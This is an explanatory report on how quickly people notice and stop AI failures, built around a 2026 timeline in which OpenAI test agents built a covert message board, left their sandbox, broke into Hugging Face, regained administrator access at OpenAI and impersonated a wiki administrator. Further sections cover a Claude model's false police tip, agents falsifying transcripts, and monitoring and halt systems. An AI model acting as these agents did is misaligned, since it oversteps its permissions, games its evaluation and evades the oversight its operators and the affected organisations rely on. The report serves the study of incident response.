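The outcome of an AI failure depends on how fast people react, unless the harm takes years, which leaves plenty of time to respond, or something like nine seconds, which leaves almost none. The best evidence on reaction times comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published dates for failures of their own systems, and in one case times to the minute.

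When an AI system fails, someone has to notice that something is wrong, find the source, stop it and repair the damage. Detection time is how long it takes to notice. Response time usually covers finding and stopping the source, since harm can keep growing until then. Repair often comes last, but a poor repair lets the failure start again.

Being quick at one part of the response doesn't help much if another part is slow. Knight Capital's staff noticed the unwanted trades almost at once but could not work out where they came from. Different organisations may also handle different parts. If one company's AI breaks into another company's computers, the victim may be the first to notice, but only the AI's owner can switch it off.

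### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

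OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without open internet access. But agents had begun leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. The table combines times from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
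| 12 May | Post the first message on the board | |
| 26 May | Reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team observes the board and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overload the server until it fails | OpenAI opens a security incident, takes the server offline and starts a rebuilt one |
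| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Reach the internet again (00:06) and start a new message board (16:01) | |
| 11 July | Obtain internal data from Hugging Face (04:38) and run commands on one of its machines (16:07) | |
| 12–13 July | Gain administrator access to several groups of machines and copy private code | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
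| 19 July | Attack OpenAI's own systems | An alert reaches OpenAI (12:03), which starts stopping the tests (17:37) |
| 20 July | | OpenAI learns that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI makes this public |

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the new message board and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

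Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the research group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Their work did not cover OpenAI's investigation, and they did not check the company's technical report. The times for OpenAI's response therefore rest on the company's word, though many of them are unflattering.

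### Six weeks of warning signs

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. Its team noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access about 46 days before the agents obtained data from Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the agents obtained the data. On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the first tests about five and a half hours after an alert, so even two weeks should have been ample time to intervene.

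The early warnings therefore failed for reasons other than the agents' speed. In June, staff noticed the activity and correctly identified its source, but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the board, or did not understand its significance, in early July. The company concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

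The signals were probably less clear at the time than they look now. An anonymous OpenAI employee quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while and that staff always tried to fix each one. If agents often break small rules without consequences, one more case does not look like the start of an attack on another company.

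In early July, OpenAI had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after it opened the incident. It resumed the tests the next day, and within about 24 hours agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had closed the openings it knew about, but the agents were still inclined to look for others.

### Hours for the agents, days for the companies

Hugging Face probably took two to five days to notice the break-in. The agents got in on Saturday 11 July, and the company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected them "earlier this week".

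| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Internet access to first internal data from Hugging Face | 3.2 days |
| First internal data to running commands on a Hugging Face machine | 11.5 hours |
| First commands to administrator access on several groups of machines | under 13 hours |
| First internal data to last recorded action | 2.4 days |
| First internal data to Hugging Face noticing | probably 2 to 5 days |
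| First internal data to OpenAI's alert | 8.3 days |
| OpenAI's alert to the first stopped tests | 5.6 hours |
| Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI recognising its own agents | about 4 days |

After the agents obtained internal data, they took about a day to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. Neither company noticed in that time, so detection alone took longer than the escalation.

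Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but not at that speed. The attack also began on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

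Identifying the source took several more days even though both companies were investigating. Hugging Face reported the crime to the police, knowing that an autonomous system had attacked it but not which model it was or whose. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Until then, OpenAI did not know that the agents it could have switched off were the ones attacking Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could not switch them off itself.

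Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they stole a key from the rebuilt server that let them act as its administrators, and OpenAI did not notice. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first test shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created another administrator account. OpenAI deleted that account eight hours later.

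Stopping took hours to days, depending on what counts as stopped. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym tests by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

### Why the damage stayed limited

These events can also be read as more reassuring, because Hugging Face caught the break-in before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. Its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort important alerts from routine ones, detected the attack. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the attacker's records, which took hours instead of days. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open model,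 GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

Both companies repaired their systems. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It closed the openings, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

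However, the limited damage is weak evidence that the response was fast enough, because by 12 July the agents had enough access to do much more harm than they did. The agents were looking for information about a test, and Fortune reports that whenever one used a destructive command on Hugging Face's cloud systems, it ran the command only as a simulation. A saboteur with the same access could have started deleting things immediately.

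It's also unclear how much the response did to end the attack, which may already have been slowing down when Hugging Face evicted the attacker. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including all the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, and that the others were finding little they could use. By noze's count, the number of actions halved that day and again on 13 July.

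The agents were also more dangerous than the products OpenAI sells. In later experiments, the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This lowers the risk to customers, but the danger inside laboratories remains. Developers test their newest models before anyone else can use them, and they turn some safeguards off to measure the worst those models could do. According to the employee quoted by Booth, OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

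### Failures that came to light months later

Five days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, an Anthropic model caused a much smaller failure that took far longer to discover. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and on 18 July the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder.

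Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (date from CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). On 9 October it reported a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, and US government agencies ran some of those sites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

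The police called the delay "unacceptable", but the tip seems to have done little harm because they had marked it as spam, even though nobody knew that an AI had written it. A long detection time is much less dangerous when the harm does not grow in the meantime. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives might have spent weeks on a false lead, and an innocent person might have come under suspicion.

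Hugging Face noticed its incident first, but affected organisations do not always do so. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had reached real companies' systems. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies had not noticed. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

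Organisations affected by an AI failure do not always hear about it promptly. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent entered, without authorisation, a system connected with Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI informed the government in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the timing unacceptable. Until someone tells the affected organisation, it cannot check its records or replace its passwords, even if the developer has already stopped the agent.

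### Faster alerts and a 35-second halt

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring that reads its models' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary.

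OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Stopping the agents within an hour of that alert would have prevented the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI checked the monitoring against an incident it already understood, and recognising a known incident is easier than recognising a new one.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot on the internet, which its task did not allow. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. 罗 reports that staff were confused about whether to pause it, and that it took two and a half hours for someone to shut it down by hand. Deciding and stopping were the slowest part this time, whereas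 in July it had been noticing the failure.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The table gives estimates of what such a halt would have saved if someone had ordered it as soon as the alert came.

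| Failure | Start to alert | Alert to stop | Total with a 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 199 hours | 5.6 hours | 199 hours instead of 205 |
| Escape of 20 September | 15 minutes | more than 2 hours | 16 minutes instead of about 150 |
| False police tip | more than two months | nothing left to stop | no change |

For the break-in, the halt would have cut the total delay by less than 3 percent. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents' last recorded action there came almost six days before OpenAI's alert. It could have protected OpenAI's secrets, which the agents read two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. In September, when the alert came quickly, the halt would have cut the delay by nearly 90 percent.

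A fast halt is most useful when noticing is fast too. One way to achieve both is to have the monitoring trigger the halt. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training now stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI already had an automatic stop in September, so this one has to work more reliably.

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a halt that took 35 seconds would have come too late even with instant detection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that checks a model's actions before they run for signs that the model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the classifier could still miss these signs, as in OpenAI's 20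 September case, where monitoring had missed earlier attempts to contact outside services.

More sensitive monitoring would miss fewer attempts but raise more false alarms. If a team receives 20 false alarms a day and spends 30 minutes on each, clearing them takes ten hours a day. The team will then be tempted to check alarms less carefully, and might dismiss a real one. Stopping the system automatically saves that time but interrupts a lot of harmless work.

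Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have already done. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The company then had to rebuild several systems. Stolen passwords keep working until someone replaces them, even after the model that stole them has stopped.

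### Incidents missing from the record

The average detection time covers only failures that have been detected, so it makes monitoring look faster than it is, especially soon after the failures happen. Suppose 100 failures occur on 1 July, and staff notice 60 of them after one day and the other 40 after 90 days. At the end of July, the record contains 60 failures with an average detection time of one day. By October it contains all 100, and the average is almost 37 days, though the monitoring has not changed. If there are other failures that nobody ever finds, the October average is also too low.

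When a company searches its records for the first time, it finds many old failures at once. The long delays in noticing them then become public, but they do not mean that the company's monitoring has got worse. The record of failures for 2026 has grown in much this way. 罗 reports that OpenAI knew of about 24 incidents of bad behaviour by agents in mid-September, that the number was still rising as staff searched old records, and that the full review would take months.

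The start of a failure can also be hard to date. The 15 minutes in September run from the event that raised the alert, and counting from the earlier attempts that the monitoring missed would give a longer time. The Hugging Face figures depend even more on the starting point. If the failure began with the first message on 12 May, an OpenAI team noticed it after about two weeks, and the company then took almost eight weeks to stop it. If it began when the agents obtained data from Hugging Face, OpenAI was slow to notice and fairly quick to stop the tests.

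Some failures are more likely to be recorded than others. People soon complain when an agent deletes a database or crashes a server, but they may not notice when one reads data it should not see. Undetected failures are therefore probably milder on average than known ones, but they may include the cases where an agent best concealed its actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the agent transcripts they evaluated, all of which looked like tests of the method. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

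Noticing a failure can also depend on luck. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. Booth reports that the company found out because the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. Without that email, the company might have found out much later or not at all.

Systematic searches depend less on luck. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found three cases in more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate is more informative than a list of incidents without a total. But reviewers find only the kinds of failure they look for, and Anthropic's later report showed that Claude had also taken unintended actions outside those tests. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the cybersecurity incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period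 when they occurred.

Companies also decide which failures the public hears about. California and New York require large AI developers to report safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. According to Booth, the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The public record therefore overrepresents companies that search for their own failures and publish what they find, and a company with no reported incidents may not have looked for any.

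## What evidence could settle the pace of each kind of failure

Waiting for more incidents is a slow way to learn which camp is right about the pace, because both expect much the same from the next few years. In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop that looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. According to the camps' joint essay in Asterisk, the effort failed, to everyone's surprise.

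Both camps thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and the world would look much as it did in 2025. The *AI 2027* members only barely agreed with this, since their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* group has since moved its dates earlier, so the two camps' predictions may diverge sooner, but a calm 2027 would be fairly easy to reconcile with either view.

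### What a quiet year shows

Suppose one view gives a 30 percent chance each year of an incident that outruns the response, and the other gives 5 percent. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely can update like this:

new belief in the fast view = F ÷ (F + S)

The chance of an incident in a given year is 30 percent under the fast view and 5 percent under the slow view. If belief in the fast view starts at 50 percent, a quiet year lowers it only to 42 percent, while a year with an incident raises it to 86 percent.

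| What happens | Belief in the fast view |
|---|---|
| One quiet year | 42% |
| Three quiet years | 29% |
| Ten quiet years | under 5% |
| An incident in the first year | 86% |
| Three quiet years, then an incident | 71% |

The probability of the fast view falls below 5 percent only after ten years without an incident, and a single incident after three such years raises it above its starting value.

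Quiet years are even weaker evidence against the fast view when capabilities are changing, because most people who fear fast failures expect them from systems more capable than today's. Suppose that, under the fast view, the yearly chance of an incident is only 6 percent for now but rises to 30 percent once AI can do most AI research. A quiet year before that point would lower belief in the fast view from 50 to 49.7 percent, and ten such years would lower it only to 47 percent. Hidden incidents weaken the evidence further. Even with a 30 percent yearly chance, if 40 percent of incidents come to light only after the year has ended, a year that looks quiet lowers belief to 46 percent instead of 42.

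Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as evidence for each view. The PocketOS deletion happened too fast for anyone to stop it, but accidents of that size are common enough that both sides expect them. At Hugging Face, the agents gained wide access before either company noticed and then did little damage, so each side could cite that case as support.

Smaller incidents can be as informative as a disaster if there are enough of them. Suppose 60 percent of small failures would do their damage before anyone notices if the fast view is right, and 20 percent if the slow view is right. If five out of ten failures do their damage unnoticed, the probability of the fast view rises from 50 to 88 percent, slightly more than after one large incident in the earlier example. This works only if small failures resemble large ones and the ten are a fair sample.

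### Predictions from 2025

Some predictions have already been tested. The Asterisk essay predicted that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but this proved wrong for mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. In November, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The same month, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited AI with the main ideas and said their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify them, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

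Both camps made this mistake, but it is still some evidence for the view of the *AI 2027* group, which had thought much faster progress plausible. It is weaker evidence about sciences that depend on experiments, because a computer can check a proof in minutes but can't speed up a clinical trial.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think such events are so random that good human forecasters are already close to the best possible score.

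Two results from the forecasting platform Metaculus show how AI systems compare with human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But the Cup is open to anyone, and beating its human entrants is easier than beating a trained team. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie.

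The prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. The professionals led by 20 points in spring 2025, and by spring 2026 the gap had almost gone. If people are close to the limit, the bots should improve little from here. A clear lead for the bots in 2027 would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although they qualified it by noting that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

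Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. This matters for pace because in *AI 2027* the AI gains power largely by influencing officials, long before it has robots. They complain that participants in existing tests have too little at stake. In one study, participants only stated whether they believed a claim, or gave up a £20 bonus to charity. A more convincing test would need to put something valuable at risk, but researchers could hardly do that without participants' consent, and participants who have been warned may be harder to persuade.

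Todd scored a much wider set of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Over 18 months, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

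### Why fast progress does not show fast harm

These misses are a good reason to expect new abilities sooner than most forecasters do. They are much weaker evidence about escalation time, because they concern test scores and sales, not how long a failure takes to become severe or how long people take to stop it. In 2026, for example, the number of recorded software flaws more than doubled, while the share that attackers exploit hardly changed.

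Test scores can also be a poor guide to what a system can do in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the score is weak evidence of an ability to practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge. Forecasting questions can have the same weakness. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

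As models improve, their abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the abilities that matter most to AI research. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is particularly hard to test with capability scores, because they expect slow effects even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. The Asterisk essay quotes them admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, though by then it would be late to start preparing for fast failures.

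### Where experts disagree

Evidence can't settle every disagreement. To find out what kind of disagreement divides AI optimists and pessimists, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each argument into its premises and compare the two sides. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. They then looked for "root" differences, which do not follow from any other difference between the two arguments.

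| Root difference on existential risk | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

Most of the rest concerned definitions. Facts made up 38.6 percent of the premises in these arguments but only half that share of the root differences, so the speakers mostly accept each other's facts and draw different conclusions from them.

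The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree largely about time, namely whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed earlier breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

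The sample is limited to guests on one podcast, and most of the pairs never debated each other. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover how the disagreements were sorted. The main result does match that of an earlier project, which traced the differences between opposing experts mainly to causes and forecasts. Those experts worked together for months, yet their views barely moved closer.

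Sarma and colleagues likewise note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so publishing more facts that everyone already accepts is unlikely to help much. It would be more useful to find measurements for which the two sides expect different results, and to write down those expectations before taking the measurements.

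The two camps said in the Asterisk essay that they were working together on such metrics, but did not describe any. A reader asked in the comments what each side would have to see within two or three years to change its mind, and proposed a hard case in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of AI research tasks while people still supply the creative ideas. If research then sped up a little and levelled off, that would favour the slow view, but if it kept accelerating, the remaining human work would not be much of a bottleneck.

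### Tests for each kind of failure

A single measure of "AI speed" would hide the differences between failures, so each kind needs its own test.

| Failure | Evidence for fast | Evidence for slow | Who could collect it | Would it come before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in deployment | Most small failures do their damage before anyone notices | Staff usually stop them in time, and the losses are reversible | Firms that use AI, cloud providers, regulators | Yes for large accidents, if small ones resemble them |
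| Cyber misuse | Attackers exploit a growing share of known flaws, and break-ins at hospitals and utilities rise | Repairs speed up and successful attacks do not rise | Security firms, software makers, government agencies | Only partly, because the first victims are the evidence |
| Self-copying | Copies on a defended test network gain computing power and keep doubling | Ordinary monitoring and divided networks stop them | Universities, security institutes | Yes, in a sealed laboratory |
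| Rapid self-improvement | Software progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips | Progress levels off unless chips increase too | AI laboratories, outside evaluators with access | Yes, but perhaps only by months |
| Physical attack | Novices with AI complete harmless practice tasks much sooner, and suppliers miss suspicious test orders | AI hardly helps with practical work, and suppliers catch the orders | Biosecurity researchers, suppliers, governments | Yes for the preparation; only drills can test the response to an outbreak |
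| Slow erosion | Within a few years, organisations can't work without AI or quickly relearn how | They keep the ability or regain it within weeks | Hospitals, public services, their regulators | Yes, if the tests begin before the skills are gone |

We can learn little about the pace of one kind of failure from evidence about another. For example, a worm that spreads in an afternoon would not show that AI research is about to accelerate, and a hospital that copes well without its AI could still lose its data in nine seconds.

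The self-copying test is the easiest to improve. Existing worm experiments used networks with planted weaknesses and few defences, so researchers could repeat them with normal monitoring and more GPUs for the worm to capture. The test for physical attacks is harder to report safely, because publishing which orders suppliers failed to stop would help a real attacker. Researchers could give those details only to suppliers and publish the overall success rate.

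### Incident reports and drills

An incident report can help settle how fast a failure escalates only if it includes times. It should give when the failure began, when the first alert came, when someone understood the alert, when the system stopped, and when the last known damage occurred. It should also state how much further the harm could have gone, since limited damage may reflect what an agent happened to be looking for.

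Developers do not always disclose failures promptly. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. On 26 May they began making edits under the name of one of its administrators, in one case by replacing a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before anyone announced it. Without knowing when staff first noticed, outsiders can't tell whether the company was slow to detect the failure or only slow to disclose it.

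Few countries have a system for collecting such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30 percent, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses matter because they happen more often than disasters and without anyone being harmed.

Drills can measure detection and response without waiting for a failure. A company could let a harmless test agent break a rule at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then record how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and stop it. In a more demanding drill, one company's agent would enter another company's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI took about four days after Hugging Face's announcement to recognise its own agents. Such delays would probably be longer between countries. The World Internet Conference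 found evident gaps in emergency response and in exercises between countries.

Outsiders have already run some tests of detection. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, the testers found new weaknesses at both companies. Fixing these should improve detection, but the escape at OpenAI on 20 September showed that people can take hours to stop an agent even after a quick alert. Companies therefore also need to rehearse deciding to stop an agent.

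It takes many drills to show that staff respond reliably, though a few can reveal a slow response. If staff stop 20 surprise test agents in a row, their failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row. Drills also overstate how well staff respond if staff know when to expect them.

### Access to laboratory data

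The evidence on self-improvement appears first inside the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues consider the most informative data to be productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of how research projects progress, all of which laboratories keep private. They also warn that a growing share of automated research doesn't prove that a takeoff has begun. If ideas are getting harder to find, laboratories may need more automation just to maintain the old pace. Outsiders would therefore also need to know how many people and chips went into the research.

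METR's access to AI companies' models and data has widened during 2026. From February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private data in a pilot, including data on trends in the pace of progress, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic then widened METR's access further, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. This matters because, as Lorica points out, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models during its study of research acceleration.

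Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also reveals little about how well the company monitors its agents or responds to alerts. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the July timeline supports its argument.

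Letting a few evaluators see the evidence doesn't make it available to everyone else. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information from METR's study, but readers still can't judge whether METR interpreted that information well.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that this would let companies learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, let outside scientists join the debate, and let the public tell rigorous evaluators from those too friendly to the companies they investigate. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI.

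Publishing all the details of how one laboratory sped up its research could help others do the same. Regulators or a trusted group of evaluators could see the full data, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, while the public sees only totals. For example, a quarterly figure for software progress per unit of computing power would reveal much about the pace without giving away many details of the methods.

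Reviews would have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink plans based on long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass half in about February 2027, although "led" and "substantially automates" may not mean the same thing. A government that checked once a year could easily learn many months late that AI had passed the halfway mark. Even frequent reviews may leave little time to act, so it makes sense to decide beforehand how to respond to each result.

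### Consequential uses and working without AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Ordinary adoption surveys can't test this, because they don't separate such tasks from routine ones. A better survey would record what AI may do without a person's approval, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how many people one mistake could affect. If many hospitals, banks and power companies soon let AI do high-stakes tasks without approval, the prediction would lose much of its support.

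Economic statistics are less useful. Research on the Danish labour market found hardly any effect from AI up to early 2024. That fits the slow view, but Sarma and colleagues explain that it also fits a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before the gains appear. They doubt that today's adoption figures can settle how quickly much more capable systems would spread, since such systems might help firms overcome obstacles to adoption. A survey of authority would avoid part of this problem because it measures exposure to failures directly, whether or not economic gains have appeared.

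For slow erosion, whether people could take the work back matters as much as how much authority AI has. An organisation could best test this by running a yearly drill without AI and comparing the results over time. Suppose an emergency call centre handles 95 percent of its normal calls without AI in the first year, 88 percent in the second and 81 percent in the third. If it needs at least 75 percent to keep callers safe, any one of these drills alone would show only that it could cope. The three results together show that it is on course to fall below 75 percent in the fourth year, which gives it a year to retrain its staff.

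In its 2025 advice to the US government, METR recommended measuring how much leading AI developers and other critical industries rely on AI. Regulators could start with the organisations that would be hardest to replace in an emergency. They would need the first results soon, because once staff have worked with AI for years, nobody will know how well they used to manage without it.
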